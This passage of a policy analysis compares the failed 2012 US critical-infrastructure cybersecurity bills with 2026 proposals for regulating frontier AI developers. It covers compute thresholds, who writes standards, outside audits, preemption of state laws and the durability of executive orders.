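| Who writes the standard | Industry proposes and the government decides | Each developer writes its own framework; under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier judges the largest developers' safeguards | Partly |
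| Who checks compliance | The owner or an outside assessor | Outside auditors, in Illinois from 2028 and under the FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| What business gets in return | Protection from punitive damages | Relief from state laws | Yes, with a different payment |
| Whether concessions won support | Hardly any | Some, from groups that wanted stronger rules | Not yet tested |

### Who is covered

Under the 2012 bills, officials would have had to study each sector and predict which failures would be catastrophic. Baker expected this to take two to four years per sector. A threshold of 10^26 operations needs no such study, because a developer can work out before training whether a model will cross it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such rules focus on computing power and well-funded companies to keep regulation narrow and its costs down.

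The drawback is that computing power measures a model's size rather than its danger. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls thresholds based purely on computing power arbitrary. Suppose a model now needs 10^26 training operations before it can help someone design a pathogen, and better methods halve that requirement every year. In two years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with a quarter of the computing power, and a threshold set at 10^26 operations would not cover it.

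The federal program for chemical plants is a closer precedent than the 2012 bills. According to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, the program applied only to plants that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and officials then addressed the danger by reviewing each plant's own security plan. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require the largest developers, as measured by revenue and spending, to hire a verifier. A regulator could therefore start work on AI much sooner than DHS could have started on water, if Congress let it adjust the thresholds as training became cheaper.

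### Who writes the standard

The electric grid is the most popular model among people who want industry to write AI standards. Christopher Covino, writing for the policy institute CEPA, notes that after the 2003 blackout Congress let an industry body write the grid's rules, subject to a federal commission's approval. Covino thinks Republicans and companies might accept a similar arrangement for AI, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could grow into such a body.

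The Cato Institute (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a federal agency would make the final decision on blocking a model, but warns that the division of work did not stay so clear in the securities industry. Mueller (2026) considers voluntary standards developed through an open process the best available option when ideal regulation is unattainable.

Mitch and colleagues found weaknesses in the rules regardless of who wrote them. Federal auditors concluded that the grid body's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recommended practice. DHS went more than ten years without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

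The 2012 sponsors had an advantage that AI legislators lack, because DHS could have started from security standards that companies already used. Leading AI laboratories still differ on how to assess a model's capabilities, when to add protection and which safeguards to choose. Covino concedes that the grid's system took decades to develop.

Beier and MacCarthy propose that a neutral technical agency such as NIST set the standards for audits. Choi, writing in Lawfare, thinks lawmakers' faith in NIST is misplaced because its recent frameworks avoid concrete measures and outcomes. NIST adopted that open-ended approach after its attempts to set federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s failed. The objection matters more once audits are compulsory, because an auditor can hardly check compliance with an instruction as loose as the Framework's "Remote access is managed".

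The political argument about industry's role is much the same as in 2012, but the practical task is harder.

### Who checks compliance

Experience since 2012 provides strong evidence against self-certification, which both versions of the bill allowed. Mitch and colleagues describe two federal programs that relied on it. Health regulators at first mostly let hospitals and insurers assess their own security. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own security until a 2019 audit found that some had not even set up multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

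A false certificate under the July bill would have been perjury, which might have made owners more careful. But a company that misunderstands its own security can sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith, so outside audits would still have been the better choice. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both require outside audits.

Outside checks also fail when the checkers do poor work or are too few. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses when researchers tested them, so companies with serious flaws could still get certificates. The number of federal health privacy investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. For AI, the quality of the licensed verifiers will therefore matter as much as the duty to hire them.

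Mitch and colleagues had too little data on actual security to say which programs protected companies best. Their cases show that companies follow rules more closely when an outsider checks, but not that audits prevent disasters.

### What business gets in return

The 2012 sponsors offered protection from punitive damages, which would not have paid for Harrow Water's safeguard. According to *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025), the idea survived in Ohio, which gives businesses legal protection if they use suitable security controls, such as those in the NIST Framework.

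It would be hard to tell how much a similar liability shield would be worth to AI developers, because the law on harm from software is unsettled. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* quotes two legal scholars who knew of no court that had found an engineer professionally negligent for writing insecure software. Some legislators want to make lawsuits easier. On October 7, 2026, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to help people harmed by AI sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

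Federal negotiators have mostly offered AI companies preemption instead. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the state versions, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism."

The Senate negotiators went further before their talks stalled. Their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could have challenged a block in federal court. John Thune, now the majority leader, was one of the three senators leading the talks. He voted twice against ending debate on the July 2012 bill.

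Preemption is worth more to an AI developer than protection from punitive damages was to most utilities, because it removes duties the developer already has. Congress could bargain with preemption, or grant it and get nothing in return, as it did with legal protection for information sharing in 2015. Many companies joined DHS's automated sharing program, but few shared anything useful, according to the inspector general's report that CSIS cites. CSIS concludes that the good faith of leading AI companies should not rule out binding duties to share information about risks.

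### Whether concessions won support

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had more success with their revisions than the 2012 sponsors did. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft but called the July bill the strongest safety proposal to date. Purser praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions.

But the two sets of sponsors made concessions to different people. Lieberman and Collins weakened their bill to win over opponents of regulation. Obernolte and Trahan left the states more power, which pleased groups that wanted stronger rules and gave business less. Their experience therefore doesn't show that weaker duties would win over opponents of AI regulation.

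California's SB 1047 is a better test. Its amendments won Anthropic's cautious approval, but other large developers still opposed the bill. The 2012 sponsors won less than that from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and neither bill became law.

### Developers who ask for rules

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois audit law, according to Beier and MacCarthy. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* sets out the company's plan for national rules. Unlike the technology companies that backed the 2012 bills, these AI developers are asking for rules that would apply to themselves.

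The government can also find out more easily where AI companies stand. In 2012 Rockefeller had to write to 500 chief executives to learn whether they agreed with the Chamber. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that international governance of frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. A Senate committee could question all their chief executives in one day.

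The most obvious condition of their support is preemption, and another may be protection from the president. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recount in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that officials signaled interest in a clampdown, then met resistance from people aligned with Silicon Valley. The order Trump signed in June created only a voluntary framework.

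Yet Beier and MacCarthy write that the administration also used its authority over exports as a "kill switch" in what they call "the Mythos-Fable situation", and that it could keep issuing arbitrary enforcement letters whatever Congress passed. Obama had no comparable authority over water and power companies, which could expect few consequences if the 2012 bill failed. An AI developer has to compare a federal statute with what a president might do without one. The FRONTIER Act would restrict developers, but it would also limit the government by guaranteeing hearings and deadlines.

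This makes the developers' requests more believable, because the developers have a selfish reason to mean them. It also means their support could fade under a president who promised to leave them alone.

### A few companies and three state laws

Enforcement is much cheaper when there are so few companies to supervise. The health privacy rules cover more than a million organizations, and at one point the government had 60 investigators for them, or one for roughly every 17,000. With the same 60 investigators, it could assign six to each of ten AI developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that the law can deal with such a small industry without a massive near-term increase in the government's capacity.

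Other differences make AI harder to regulate. An AI developer can create the hazard itself, whereas a water company mainly has to stop intruders from misusing equipment that is otherwise safe. Developers also know more about their models than the government does. They are few but rich, and Covino warns that small water utilities and technology giants are "in different leagues" in influencing legislators.

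State laws make the politics of AI in Washington different from those of 2012. When the 2012 bill failed, most infrastructure owners had no new duties, so its opponents only had to prevent a vote. If Congress does nothing about AI, the California, New York and Illinois laws stay in force. Companies that want a single national rule therefore need 60 votes in the Senate, as the 2012 bill's supporters did, and the Senate has already voted 99 to 1 against blocking state laws without a federal replacement.

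The most important difference between the two cases is that delay helped the opponents of regulation in 2012, but partly helps its supporters in 2026.

### Why one executive order lasted and the other did not

When Trump first took office in 2017, he revoked eleven of Obama's executive orders and amended two, according to *Between Two Fires*. He kept the 2013 cybersecurity order. In June 2025 he amended two other cybersecurity orders, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) does not mention the 2013 order. However, he revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office.

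The 2013 order most likely lasted because it imposed no duties on private companies, so they had little reason to want it revoked. Biden's AI order did impose a reporting duty, and the voluntary testing agreements from his term outlasted it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes an order that did impose a duty on business. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. Three cases can't establish a rule, but *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) also attributes how long orders last partly to their fixed characteristics.

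Timing also mattered. By 2017, companies were using the Framework and a statute supported NIST's work on it, but the AI reporting rule was still unfinished when Trump returned to office.

An executive order that nobody opposes can outlast a law with an expiry date. The 2013 order is still in place, but Congress let the legal authority for the chemical program expire in 2023, as Mitch and colleagues note, and DHS could no longer enforce the rules that Ridge had held up as a warning.

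### A step toward law or a substitute for it

Voluntary measures can make a law easier to pass by giving legislators a text that companies already know, but they can also make a law seem unnecessary.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the second possibility with experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programs. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explained that companies may do more than the law requires to weaken support for stricter laws.

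Several events in cybersecurity fit that account. For example, the administration decided against new requirements in 2014, the FCC retreated in 2025, and for years pipeline companies had only voluntary guidelines.

The Framework may not have caused the lack of new laws, though. *Reframing the Debate on Cybersecurity Regulations*, by Kayyem and Zabierek, found Congress no closer to broad mandates a decade after the February bill. They blamed the fear of big government that business groups had encouraged in 2012. That fear was strong enough to defeat the bill before the Framework existed.

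Other events fit the view that voluntary measures lead to law. The electricity industry set up its standards body after a 1965 blackout left more than 30 million people without power. Some companies did not fully follow its voluntary standards, so the body itself asked Congress for legal power and received it in 2005, two years after a larger blackout. The Defense Department also turned NIST's security requirements into contract terms.

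The Framework also entered the law indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, expects companies to take reasonable security measures. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) argues that companies using the Framework also reduce their legal risk. But NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) notes that NIST's frameworks let each organization decide how much risk is acceptable.

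In each of these cases, compliance became mandatory because of something besides the voluntary standard, such as a blackout, a large government customer or an agency that already had legal authority. Pipelines and water systems both had voluntary guidance, but only pipelines got binding security standards, because TSA already had the power to issue them. The Framework influenced the content of later rules much more than it influenced whether anyone adopted them.

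AI has moved from voluntary commitments to enforceable law faster than the electric grid did, which took about 40 years. By 2024, sixteen companies, including the leading American developers, had joined the White House commitments. That is close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect against regulation, but California still passed an enforceable law, which took effect two and a half years after the first commitments. In the states, at least, voluntary commitments on AI have been a step toward law.

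In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, Tews (2026) asks whether the voluntary framework in Trump's June order could become coercive in practice. The Chamber had the same fear about the July 2012 bill. The record since 2013 gives more reason to worry that officials will instead cite a voluntary program as proof that the country needs nothing more.
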